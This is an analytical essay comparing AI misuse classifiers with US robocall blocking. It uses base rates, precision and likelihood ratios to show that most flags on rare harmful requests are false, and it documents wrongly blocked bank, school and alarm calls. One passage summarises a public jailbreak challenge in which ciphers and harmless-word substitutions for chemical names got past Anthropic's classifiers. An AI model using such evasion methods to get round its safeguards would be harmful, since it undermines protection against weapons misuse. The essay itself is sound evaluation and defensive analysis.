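# Tuning AI misuse safeguards when harmful requests are rare and false blocks are costly: lessons from robocall blocking

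## How call blocking and AI misuse filters work

A misuse filter is an automated check that stops or changes an AI system's response when the request or the answer looks harmful. AI companies use these filters to keep their models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. Nearly all users have harmless aims, so a company has to pick out a few dangerous requests from a very large number of harmless ones. Each time the filter wrongly flags a harmless request, someone loses a useful answer.

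US telephone companies face a similar problem. In 2017 their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), adopted rules that let them block some suspicious calls before the phone rings, with the aim of stopping illegal robocalls. A robocall is dialed by a machine and plays a recorded or artificial voice, and many robocalls are lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) mentions lawful calls about school closures, prescription reminders and flight updates, as well as fake tax demands and car-warranty scams. People in the United States received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person, including both lawful and unlawful calls. Whether a robocall is illegal often depends on whether the recipient had agreed to receive it, and the telephone company has no direct way of knowing that.

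### A call from caller to recipient

When a pharmacy's system calls a customer's mobile phone to say that a prescription is ready, the call goes first to the pharmacy's own telephone company, the originating carrier. The carrier adds a digital signature under STIR/SHAKEN, a framework for defence against spoofing, which means displaying a false number on the recipient's screen. The signature includes one of three grades. Full attestation means the carrier knows the customer placing the call and has confirmed their right to use the number. Partial attestation means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. Gateway attestation means it can vouch for neither, as with calls that enter from outside its network.

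The signature is limited evidence that a call is legitimate. The Congressional Research Service reports that only about 45% of call traffic carries full attestation, partly because smaller carriers still depend on older, non-internet equipment. STIR/SHAKEN also uses only routing data, so a fraudster who has properly rented a number can presumably get full attestation for it.

The call may pass through several intermediate carriers. Each US carrier on the route must check the displayed number against a do-not-originate list, which contains numbers that no genuine call should come from. These include invalid numbers, numbers with no user, and numbers that subscribers use only to receive calls, such as certain lines of the US tax authority. *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (FCC, 2025) extended this duty to every carrier in the path but did not require complete lists.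 The numbering company Somos had told the FCC that about 70% of ten-digit combinations belong to no carrier, and some carriers' equipment cannot hold a list of that size.

At this stage, any call displaying a number on the list is blocked without being scored. A careful list should produce few mistakes, because a lawful caller has no reason to display a number on it. It can still block lawful calls if a carrier puts an unused number into service before the list is updated.

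The uncertain decision falls to the terminating carrier, the recipient's own telephone company. It checks the signature and turns to an analytics engine, a company that scores calls from calling patterns and complaints. In 2020, according to Commsrisk's *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN*, AT&T worked with Hiya, T-Mobile with First Orion and Verizon with TNS. The FCC, in *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019), listed signals that such scoring might combine:

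- large bursts of calls in a short time
- a low average call duration, or a low share of calls that connect
- numbers dialled in sequence
- caller IDs that imitate the recipient's own neighbourhood
- many complaints about one line

None of these signals requires anyone to listen to the call. A pharmacy chain that sends ten thousand twenty-second reminders on a Monday morning will look suspicious on at least two of them.

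When the pharmacy calls, the customer's phone may ring as usual, ring with a warning such as "Scam Likely" on the screen (call labelling), or not ring at all because the carrier has blocked the call. Full attestation makes it more likely that the phone rings without a warning. Customers can opt out of default blocking.

### The rules that permit blocking

Telephone companies have a legal duty to complete calls, and the FCC long treated blocking as a breach of that duty except in rare cases. It has since widened the exceptions. An order adopted on 16 November 2017 (Federal Register, 2018) let carriers block calls from do-not-originate, invalid, unallocated and unused numbers. On 6 June 2019 the FCC ruled that carriers may block unwanted calls by default, using any reasonable analytics, if customers can opt out. The TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019, widened the FCC's powers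 and led to the STIR/SHAKEN mandate. The FCC then issued two orders in 2020 titled *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls*. The first, on 16 July, created safe harbours that shield carriers from liability for good-faith blocking errors. The second, on 29 December, required carriers to police their networks better, extended the safe harbour to some blocking inside the network, and added duties of notice and redress, according to the FCC's summary. An order of 27 February 2025 required all carriers to block calls from do-not-originate numbers and to use a single code to tell callers when they have been blocked based on analytics. The first requirement has been in force since 15 December 2025, according to a later FCC notice, and the second since 25 March 2026, under the FCC's published rule.

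Blocking calls based on a score is still voluntary; the FCC declined to take up a mandate in 2025. Since then it has focused mostly on callers and the carriers that let their calls onto the network. In October 2025 it proposed that carriers show recipients verified caller names (FCC, *Commission Sets Out Proposals to Verify Caller Identity and Origination*, 28 October 2025). The same proposal would delete some outdated call-blocking rules (Mondaq, *FCC Seeks Comment on New Proposed Caller Identity Verification Requirements*). On 30 April 2026 the FCC proposed stricter vetting of customers, and its chairman complained that some originating carriers do too little vetting (Carr, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, 2026). It then made proposals on vetting upstream carriers (FCC, May 2026) and on the register of carriers' anti-robocall plans (FCC, July 2026). On 19 November 2026 it voted to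 bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026).

### An AI request from prompt to answer

Suppose a chemistry student asks an AI model how a toxic industrial compound damages the lungs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one set of checks that such a question might pass through on Claude models. An input classifier, a model separate from the main one, scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the request passes, the main model may still refuse, because Anthropic trains Claude to decline questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. If the model answers, an output classifier scores the answer too.

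Anthropic built these classifiers from a written list of principles that separates allowed content, such as a recipe for mustard, from disallowed content, such as a recipe for mustard gas. With Claude's help, the company generated many artificial requests and answers of both kinds, translated some into other languages, rewrote some in the style of known attacks, and trained the classifiers on the result. It also added a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor to limit false blocks, usually called over-refusal in AI.

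Developers add classifiers to models that already refuse harmful requests because those refusals are fairly easy to bypass. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training should prevent. Anthropic ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 86% worked without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. Anthropic generated the prompts itself, so the figures describe kinds of attack it already knew about.

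The student gets an answer, a refusal or a fallback, in which the company passes the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A refusal by the main model and a block by a classifier may look the same to the student, but the company has to fix them in different ways. It can change a classifier's cut-off in an afternoon, whereas changing what the main model refuses generally requires more training.

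### Counting the errors

Either kind of filter can mistakenly block something harmless (a false block) or let something harmful through (a missed harm). The invented figures below show a filter at work on 1,000 calls or requests.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 (missed harms) | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 (false blocks) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

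The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the filter stops, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-block rate is the share of harmless items that it stops, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of stopped items that are harmful, here 45 of 83, or 54%. The filter classifies 957 of the 1,000 items correctly, yet nearly half of the items it stops are harmless, and that share grows as harmful items get rarer.

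All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the five missed harms but add to the 38 false blocks, and raising it would do the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a better classifier or better evidence.

People use the phrase "false positive rate" loosely. In this example, it could mean 38 out of 950 (4%) or 38 out of 83 (46%). The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026), a staff request for views on publicly rating carriers, uses the first, stricter sense and defines it as "the rate at which legitimate calls are mistakenly blocked". In Anthropic's jailbreak test, 4.4% of attacks succeeded, so 95.6% were caught, but the result doesn't measure precision because every prompt in the test was an attack.

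The FCC lets phone carriers block calls that are unwanted even if they aren't harmful, and a customer may agree to block whole categories that include lawful calls. Blocking a charity appeal might therefore be a mistake for one household but welcome to another. With AI filters, the company decides in its own policy what counts as harmful, and ordinary users can't turn the filter off for the most serious subjects.

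### Why the comparison is worth making

Call blocking and AI misuse filters both handle too many cases for people to check each call before the phone rings or each request before an AI model replies. Robocalls alone came to nearly 140 million a day in April 2026. One setting therefore decides a great many cases, and an error in that setting affects everyone whose calls or questions resemble the bad ones.

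Both also work from indirect evidence. The carrier sees the pattern of calls but not what is said, while the AI company sees the words but often knows little about who is asking or why. The student's question about lung damage could be identical to a poisoner's. The stakes differ much more than the evidence does. The median reported loss to telephone fraud in 2023 was $1,480, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by the FCC, while Anthropic built its classifiers with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in mind. A rate of missed harm that a telephone company could tolerate might be far too high for an AI company.

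Adversaries also adapt. During the 2017 rulemaking, the telephone company ZipDX warned that robocallers blocked on one number would simply spoof another. The FCC did not really dispute this, but replied in the Federal Register that protecting the numbers most useful to scammers, such as the tax authority's, was worth doing anyway. The warning has held up reasonably well. The Congressional Research Service finds that robocall volumes often dip after a new countermeasure, then rebound as callers work around it. A draft of the 2017 order, the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2017), estimated 2.4 billion robocalls a month for 2016, well below the figure for April 2026. That rise does not show that blocking failed, since both counts include lawful calls and nobody knows what the total would have been without blocking.

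The same behaviour occurs with AI filters, but faster. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past the classifiers protecting a version of Claude, and 339 people got past at least one of eight test questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them using a single method for every question. Successful methods included ciphers that the output classifier could not interpret and harmless words substituted for chemical names.

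Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week, but noted that in ordinary service it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger them and then update the classifiers. The FCC reasoned similarly in 2019, when it declined to set detailed rules for when a carrier may block calls. It thought rigid rules could help callers evade blocking and would stop carriers from adjusting as calling patterns changed.

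## Why most alarms are false when harmful requests are rare

The filter in the invented table of 1,000 requests had a precision of 54% at a base rate of 5%. If harmful requests become much rarer and the filter doesn't change, its precision falls sharply. This follows from arithmetic and holds for any filter.

### Working out precision

Call the base rate b, the catch rate c and the false-block rate f. Out of N requests, N × b are harmful, and the filter stops a share c of them. The other N × (1 − b) are harmless, and the filter stops a share f of those. Dividing the harmful requests stopped by all those stopped cancels N:

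precision = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

For the table, that comes to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.038), or 54%.

Suppose a larger service, where harm is much rarer, receives 1,000,000 requests. Ten are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those. The base rate and the catch rate are both assumptions. Nobody outside the AI companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, knows the base rate for the most serious kinds of misuse. The 95% is close to what Anthropic's classifiers caught in its test with artificial jailbreaks.

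Anthropic has published two figures that are realistic values for the false-block rate. Its first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in a sample of real ones, and a later version flagged 0.05% of traffic in January 2026. Both figures include correct blocks, but harm is so rare here that these barely change the rates.

At a false-block rate of 0.38%, the filter stops about 3,800 harmless requests along with nine or ten harmful ones. Precision is about 0.25%, or one correct flag in 400. At 0.05%, it stops about 500 harmless requests, and precision is about 1.9%, or one in 54. Cutting false blocks nearly eightfold is a large engineering gain, but 98 flags in 100 would still be false. A better catch rate would hardly help, because a filter that caught all ten harmful requests at the same 0.05% false-block rate would have a precision of just under 2%.

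### The odds form and the likelihood ratio wall

The same sum is easier to do in odds. A base rate of 1 in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999 that a given request is harmful. Dividing the harmful requests stopped by the harmless requests stopped gives:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (catch rate ÷ false-block rate)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely the filter is to flag a harmful request than a harmless one. In the example, it is 250 at the 0.38% rate and 1,900 at the 0.05% rate. A flag that multiplies the odds of harm by 1,900 is very strong evidence by most standards, but it raises those odds only from 1:99,999 to about 1:53.

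Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to find how strong a flag has to be. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the odds that a flagged request is harmful must be at least 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − b) ÷ b, where b is the base rate. That minimum is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 99,999 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests could reach 99,999 only by blocking fewer than one harmless request in 105,000.

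Pollanen studies the software that US courts use to judge whether defendants will commit violence if released before trial. Roughly 2–5% of defendants are re-arrested for violence. At a 3% base rate, these tools would need a ratio of 32 for half their flags to be correct, but their ratios are about 2 to 6. One tool, COMPAS, has a ratio of 4.3. In Florida data with a broad definition of violence and a base rate of 17.3%, 47% of its "high risk" flags were correct. With the same ratio and a 3% base rate, 12% would be correct. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores so that its stated probabilities match actual outcomes doesn't change the ratio at any cut-off.

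AI filters are perhaps less limited than the word "wall" suggests. Pretrial tools can't improve much because criminal records hold little information about future violence, whereas the wording of a request may hold a lot. If the assumed catch rate is anywhere near right, the AI filter's ratio of 1,900 is already hundreds of times higher than that of pretrial tools. It is still about fifty times too low for a flag to be right half the time.

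Computer security faced this problem earlier. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that suppressing false alarms, rather than recognising intrusions, is what limits such a detector. Several systems with published results had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the target.

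Axelsson worried mostly that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A filter that blocks automatically acts on every alarm, so the harm from false alarms falls on the people it blocks.

### Why test results look better than this

Developers seldom test filters at realistic base rates. Measuring the catch rate reliably takes many harmful examples, so test sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless items. These sets work well for measuring the catch rate and the false-block rate separately, but precision and accuracy measured on them don't apply to real use, where harmful requests are rare.

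In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for hijacked AI agents, which an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in what they read. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that also included normal cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then tested several detectors of their own. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. About half the sessions in the test data were attacks, so its precision there was roughly 80%. Precision falls to 7.6% if 2% of sessions are attacks, and to 0.4% if 0.1% are. The AUROC stays at 0.879 because it doesn't depend on the attack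 rate.

The choice of harmless examples matters about as much. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. An AI company that tests a biology filter on everyday chat will therefore underestimate how often it flags biology students' harmless requests.

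Accuracy is even less useful. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate at a 1% base rate. In the million-request example, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.999% accurate, compared with 99.95% for the filter with the 0.05% false-block rate.

A balanced test can also lead to a bad threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) evaluated misuse classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, and chose the threshold that maximised the catch rate plus the share of harmless items let through. That is reasonable in a paper about formal guarantees, but in a live service the rule would give raising the catch rate by one percentage point the same weight as lowering the false-block rate by one point. In the million-request example, the first change would catch an average of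 a tenth of one more harmful request, while the second would let through 10,000 more harmless ones. A hundred harmless items are also far too few to tell a false-block rate of 0.05% from zero.

### Requests, sessions and users

If 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, the share of users who send harmful requests can still vary widely. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 users who send 20 each, and two of those users sent all ten harmful ones. The base rate is then 1 in 100,000 by request but 1 in 25,000 by user.

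Precision is lower when the company counts users instead of requests, because several correct flags on the same harmful user count as one. If false blocks fall at random, a harmless user with 20 requests has about a 1% chance of at least one false block at the 0.05% rate. The filter therefore flags about 500 harmless users along with the two harmful ones, so precision is 0.4% by user, compared with 1.9% by request.

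Units can differ even within a single result. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier, built at the company Reflection AI, that reads a model's internal activity as it works. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful chunks (single requests, actions or explanations) at a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless traces (records of whole conversations). Dividing 93.1% by 5% gives about 19, but this isn't a proper likelihood ratio because the first rate is per chunk and the second is per trace. A trace contains many chunks, any of which could trigger a false flag, so the ratio for a single chunk is probably higher. The harmless traces were also deliberately difficult, so the false-flag rate on ordinary traffic is presumably below 5%.

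Counting by user does let evidence build up, which is a big advantage. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 has a harmful aim, and that every request from such a user reflects it. One flag at the ratio of 1,900 moves the odds that a user has a harmful aim to about 1 to 53. A second flag multiplies those odds by 1,900 again, to about 36 to 1, a probability of 97%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the flags are independent once we know whether the user is harmful. Among harmless users, for example, one flag must not make another more likely. This is almost certainly untrue, because a toxicology student asks about toxicology all term, and whatever triggered the filter on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. If a harmless user with one flag has a 50% chance of getting a second, the second flag has a ratio of only 1.9. The odds that the user is harmful then rise to about 1 to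 28, or a probability of 3.5%.

Pollanen describes a related problem with criminal records. In a worked example, two groups offend at the same 3% rate, but heavier policing of one group puts more risk markers on the records of its members who would never offend. Precision is 64% for the lightly policed group and 11% for the heavily policed one. Biologists and security researchers may similarly collect flags from AI filters by doing their jobs.

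It may help to wait before acting on an alarm about a user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such a delay, and in its simulations a simple waiting rule worked better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. An AI company can wait for more evidence before closing an account, but not before deciding whether to send an answer that might help someone make a weapon. Call analytics engines are better placed because a number that makes thousands of calls leaves evidence with thousands of recipients, at least until the caller switches numbers.

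### How common bad calls are

Unwanted calls also make up a much larger share of phone calls than harmful requests do of AI requests. TNS (2021), one of the analytics engines, found that 37% of calls to US landlines and 17% to US mobiles in 2020 were unwanted. Hiya (2023), another engine, estimated that 10% of phone calls in 2022 were spam or fraud, based on more than 243 billion calls worldwide. TNS (2026) reported that 10–12% of calls that pass caller ID verification are unwanted.

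Other published percentages use different denominators. The 28% in Hiya's *State of the Call 2024* (2024) is a share of calls from unknown numbers. Telecompetitor reports that the call-screening firm YouMail found about 60% of US robocalls in April 2026 were telemarketing or scams, but that percentage excludes calls people dial by hand. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.56 billion US robocalls a month in 2025, but calculating a base rate from that count also requires the total number of calls.

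This evidence is imperfect, because the figures come mostly from companies that sell call protection and depend on those companies' own scoring, including its mistakes. They also measure unwanted calls rather than illegal ones, and TNS includes nuisance calls with no malicious intent. The share of calls that are illegal is presumably lower, and there doesn't seem to be a good estimate of it. But it would have to be thousands of times lower to match the base rate of harmful requests assumed for AI.

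The assumed rate is hard to check because there seems to be no published estimate of the share of AI requests that are serious attempts at catastrophic harm. Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate suggests a ceiling for the weapons-related requests that its classifiers target. Even if every flag were correct, the harmful requests caught would be only 1 in 2,000 of all requests, and if the classifiers catch 95% of harmful requests, the total can't be much higher. That is already about 200 times rarer than Hiya's spam and fraud calls, and the true figure is probably a good deal lower, because it's hard to believe that every flag was correct.

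The problem is much milder for broader kinds of harm. *PreAct-Bench (2026)*, a test of whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour by AI models, uses a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of user queries that are malicious. For a filter aimed at that sort of misuse, harmful requests are roughly as common as robocalls are for a telephone company.

The table applies the two ratios from the million-request example to each of these base rates. Real call-scoring systems may have much lower ratios, so the telephone rows show only the effect of the base rate.

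| Base rate | Ratio needed for a flag to be right half the time | Precision at a ratio of 250 | Precision at a ratio of 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (unwanted calls to US mobiles, 2020) | 4.9 | 98% | 99.7% |
| 10% (spam and fraud calls worldwide, 2022) | 9 | 97% | 99.5% |
| 8% (malicious AI queries, broadly defined) | 11.5 | 96% | 99.4% |
| 1% (Pollanen's worked example) | 99 | 72% | 95% |
| 0.001% (assumed rate of catastrophic AI misuse) | 99,999 | 0.25% | 1.9% |

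A fairly crude call filter can therefore be right about most of the calls it flags, while an AI filter with a ratio hundreds of times higher is wrong about nearly all the requests it flags.

### Does low precision make a filter bad?

Higher precision does not necessarily make a filter better, because a company can raise precision by catching fewer harmful requests. When 98 of every 100 flags are false, precision is 2%. If the company set the threshold so high that the filter flagged only two of the million requests, one harmful and one harmless, precision would rise to 50%, but nine of the ten harmful requests would get through.

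At a precision of 1.9%, a filter blocks about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It could be well worth it if the harmful request had a real chance of leading to mass deaths and each blocked user lost a few minutes, but it could be a poor choice if the dangerous answer was in any university library. Anthropic knowingly accepted "a high number of false positives" from its biology filter for Claude Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic. That is the company's judgement of its own product, and it doesn't establish how much harm either kind of error does.

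Low precision does little damage when a flag leads only to another check. In one two-stage system that Anthropic tested, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. On the million requests in the example, that would mean about 100,000 flags for at most ten harmful requests, a precision of at most 0.01%.

The objection is much stronger when a flag has serious consequences for the person. Pollanen argues that courts shouldn't use a "high risk" label to support high-confidence detention decisions when its precision is below 20%. By the same reasoning, an AI company shouldn't close accounts or call the police after a single flag with 1.9% precision, because it would be acting against about 53 innocent people for every guilty one. Low precision is also hard to excuse when another filter catches as many attacks with far fewer false blocks.

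High precision is also weak evidence that a filter does little harm. At a base rate of 10%, a call filter with a 95% catch rate and a 0.38% false-block rate would stop 95,000 unwanted calls in every million, with a precision of about 97%. It would also block about 3,400 wanted calls, nearly as many as the harmless requests that the AI filter stops at the same false-block rate. In the precision figure, a blocked haircut reminder counts the same as a blocked call from a hospital returning a patient's call.

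## Blocked pharmacy, school and emergency calls

Most of the public evidence on wrongly blocked calls comes from filings that callers and carriers sent to the FCC in 2019 and early 2020, soon after it allowed blocking by default. The best-documented errors involve credit unions and banks. There is less evidence on schools, alarm companies and 911 centres, and the evidence on pharmacies is mostly requests for protection rather than reports of particular blocked calls.

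### Fraud alerts from credit unions and banks

In a letter to the FCC dated 29 January 2020, the National Association of Federally-Insured Credit Unions (NAFCU) described how one unnamed credit union found out that carriers were blocking its calls. The credit union tracked the share of its calls that met a busy signal. That share reached 6% in September 2019, more than double the usual rate, and was over 11% in October and November. From the extra busy signals, the credit union estimated that two carriers had blocked more than 100,000 calls in three months.

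Credit unions that looked into the problem complained to the carriers. One carrier put the numbers on a white list, which exempts them from blocking. Another couldn't offer a lasting fix. NAFCU added that most credit unions don't have the resources to trace busy signals.

This is fairly good evidence. The jump was large, it followed the FCC's ruling of June 2019, and a carrier that agrees to white-list a number has more or less accepted that the caller is genuine. But the 100,000 figure was inferred from averages rather than counted from logged blocks. At those busy rates it implies roughly one to three million calls, so the credit union must have been very large. It is also unclear how many of the blocked calls were fraud alerts, because credit unions also phone their members about loans and overdue debts.

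The American Bankers Association described the same problems, according to *Industry comments for robocall blocking report*, a set of summaries by TransNexus, which sells robocall-blocking software. Banks got busy signals instead of a notice that a carrier had blocked their calls. When a bank persuaded a carrier to remove a block or a label, the problem soon came back, which the association compared to playing "whack-a-mole".

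### School alerts, health surveys and reminders

Many schools use automated calling services such as SchoolMessenger to reach parents. According to RSD's school help-desk page *SchoolMessenger phone calls not being received*, the most common cause of missed calls is that wireless carriers have flagged the school's number as spam. Calls may then fail to arrive, go straight to voicemail or show up as "Spam Likely", often for families at several schools at once. One sign of this is that the school's texts and emails still get through. Support staff evidently see the problem often enough to document it, but the page doesn't show how many parents have missed a closure notice.

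NORC, a research organisation, runs the National Immunization Survey for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, mainly by telephone. It told the FCC that fewer of its calls were getting through and that analytics engines were labelling them as spam. NORC tried to get the labels corrected but found nobody who would take responsibility. Labels may not explain the whole decline, since people often ignore unknown numbers. Missing a survey call doesn't harm the person called, but if enough people miss these calls, the government knows less about who is vaccinated.

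Call blocking plausibly harms pharmacies, but this is not well documented, and the filings about pharmacies and clinics mostly describe what might go wrong. In 2019 a group led by the American Bankers Association asked the FCC to put prescription notices and healthcare reminders on a proposed list of numbers that carriers could not block. The American Dental Association asked the FCC to include dentists' numbers on such a list and to define the "large bursts" of calls that carriers may treat as suspicious. In a draft order of June 2020, the FCC turned down both of the dentists' requests because it had decided against having any such list and found no evidence that a tighter definition was needed to protect wanted calls. It adopted the order in July with few substantive changes, according to Faegre Drinker's *Safe Harbors and Erroneous Blocking Redress Measures Adopted by the FCC*.

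### Alarm companies and 911 centres

When a burglar or fire alarm goes off, the alarm company's monitoring centre may phone the customer before deciding whether to send help. According to TransNexus' *Robocall blocking report reply comments*, several companies told their trade body, the Alarm Industry Communications Committee, that carriers had blocked these calls or labelled them as fraud or spam. The committee asked the FCC to protect the calls as emergency calls. The FCC agreed that the calls can be extremely important, but declined. It advised alarm companies to report errors to the carriers and to warn customers that alarm calls might not get through unless the customers opted out of blocking.

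Calls from 911 centres carry the highest stakes. If someone dials 911 and the line drops, the centre tries to call back. NENA, the association for 911 services, told the FCC that little distinguishes these callbacks from other calls, and that it had only anecdotal reports of blocked callbacks. The analytics company TNS had also seen a few blocked calls from emergency centres, and thought centres could avoid this by displaying a valid number that can receive calls. T-Mobile's remedy was to pause blocking for a while on any phone that had just dialled 911.

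As the TNS cases show, some lawful callers display invalid numbers, perhaps because someone set up the phone system badly. Verizon likewise found that a substantial amount of traffic with invalid numbers did not appear to be illegal. These findings cast doubt on the view that blocking invalid numbers is nearly free of error.

They are also hard to reconcile with the FCC's findings. Bloomberg Law's *FCC Details Consumer Tools to Block Unwanted Robocalls* reported that the FCC's 2020 staff report found no instance of a blocking program stopping a call from an emergency provider. Yet TNS had described a few such cases in the inquiry that led to the report. The staff may have relied on what companies said about their own programs. The next year's report raised the possibility of mislabelled 911 calls, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Second Call Blocking Report* (2021).

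### Why lawful bulk callers look like robocallers

Analytics engines score the pattern of calls, not their purpose, and lawful bulk callers produce many of the same patterns as illegal ones.

| Pattern | Why an illegal caller produces it | Why a lawful caller produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Large bursts of calls | Few people fall for the scam, so the caller tries thousands | A school has to reach every family before the buses leave |
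| Short calls | Most people hang up | A reminder takes twenty seconds |
| Few answered calls | People ignore numbers they don't know | People ignore numbers they don't know |
| Repeated attempts | The dialling machine goes through its list again | An alarm centre keeps trying until someone answers |
| A toll-free number | It looks like a business | Customers can ring back free |
| Changing numbers | Carriers have blocked the old one | The old one has picked up a wrong label |
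| An invalid number on display | It hides the caller | Someone set up the phone system badly |

The table omits recorded voices because these engines don't listen to calls. Recordings probably still matter indirectly, since people who hear one may hang up sooner or complain more. Automation alone would be a poor test of harm. In November 2019, the call-screening firm YouMail classed about 22% of US robocalls as alerts and reminders and another 19% as payment reminders, compared with 12% as telemarketing.

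Even calls from a trusted sender can have a low answer rate. In the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD robocalls* (2015), a parent describes getting about two recorded calls a week from the school district. So few were useful that the parent let anything with the district's prefix go to voicemail. An engine that uses only answer rates would count the unanswered calls against the district's number.

A wrong spam label can also lead to evidence that seems to support it. According to Hiya figures that the FCC cited, people in 2019 answered 65% of calls identified as coming from a business, 18% of unidentified calls and 9% of calls marked as spam. Recipients usually see little except the number and the label, so the label probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 9%. Once a school's number is labeled as spam, fewer parents answer, and the FCC suggested that carriers might use a low share of connected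 calls as one sign that calls are unwanted.

Busy signals can similarly worsen a blocked number's score. Noble Systems, which supplies call centres, told the FCC that call centres respond to a busy signal by rescheduling the call. If the signal came from a block, the call centre keeps dialling the same person, and TNS lists repetitive calling among the habits that lower a number's score. Numeracle, a company that vets callers, had noticed that bad ratings gave callers a reason to rotate through a pool of numbers, as fraudsters do.

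Some scammers deliberately imitate legitimate calls, such as a bank's fraud alerts. NAFCU suspected that its member credit unions' alerts had trouble getting through because they were short, numerous and came from toll-free numbers. TNS reported that illegal callers were moving from spoofed internet numbers to spoofed toll-free ones. That shift makes a toll-free number stronger evidence of fraud, so a credit union's alerts look more suspicious even if the credit union changes nothing.

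### Who bears the cost of a missed call

When a carrier blocks a call inside its network, the caller may hear a busy signal, but the recipient's phone shows nothing. A parent can't complain about a school closure call they never knew about, and the school may assume they ignored it. Blocking through an app can do less harm. Verizon's app, for example, sends blocked calls to voicemail, where the recipient can still find the message.

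Some callers objected to default blocking and said people wanted their calls. The FCC (2019) replied that those people could opt out. But customers have no reason to opt out unless they know they are missing calls, which weakens the FCC's argument. Opting out also brings back scam calls along with wanted ones, such as calls from a school.

The harm from missing a blocked call ranges from none, for a sales call, to a possible death, for a callback from a 911 centre. The FCC's draft order put the benefit of avoiding unwanted and fraudulent calls at more than $13.5 billion a year. Spread over the 58.5 billion robocalls that YouMail estimated for 2019, that is about 23 cents a call. If blocking a fraud alert let a thief take $840, the median reported loss to telephone fraud in 2018, that single false block would cancel the benefit of stopping about 3,600 robocalls. This comparison is crude, because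 many of the robocalls were lawful, so the benefit per unwanted call should be higher, and a bank might refund the customer.

In the draft order, the FCC expected the gains from more rigorous blocking to "far outweigh" the occasional accidental block, although no commenter had submitted specific figures on costs or benefits. That may well be true in total, but it doesn't help the people who missed something important.

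Unlike someone who misses a blocked call, a person who asks an AI model a question can usually see that it has refused, and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If a company switched to a weaker model without telling the user, the user would be as unaware of the problem as the parent who never heard about the school closure. Other people may also lose out without knowing it, such as the patients of a doctor who gave up on a blocked question.

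### How far to trust callers and carriers

Many of the loudest complaints come from businesses that gain when carriers block less. Nine associations signed *Letter and Notice of Ex Parte Presentations* (American Bankers Association et al.), a joint response to the June 2020 draft. Eight of them represent banks, credit unions, lenders, debt collectors or loan servicers, and the ninth represents healthcare administrators. ACA International, the debt collectors' association, had earlier complained in *Concerns Regarding FCC Call Blocking and Labeling Efforts* (2019) that carriers could now "pick winners and losers" among businesses. Fraud alerts and prescription notices were much more sympathetic examples to give a regulator than calls about overdue debts.

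The most detailed figures on the callers' side come from debt collection. ACA International reported that a firm called Number Sentry followed more than 220,000 calls from 561 numbers over three weeks. Carriers blocked just over 21% of the calls and labelled about a quarter of the rest. Number Sentry judged about a quarter of those labels wrong, which works out to roughly 11,000 mislabelled calls, or 5% of the total.

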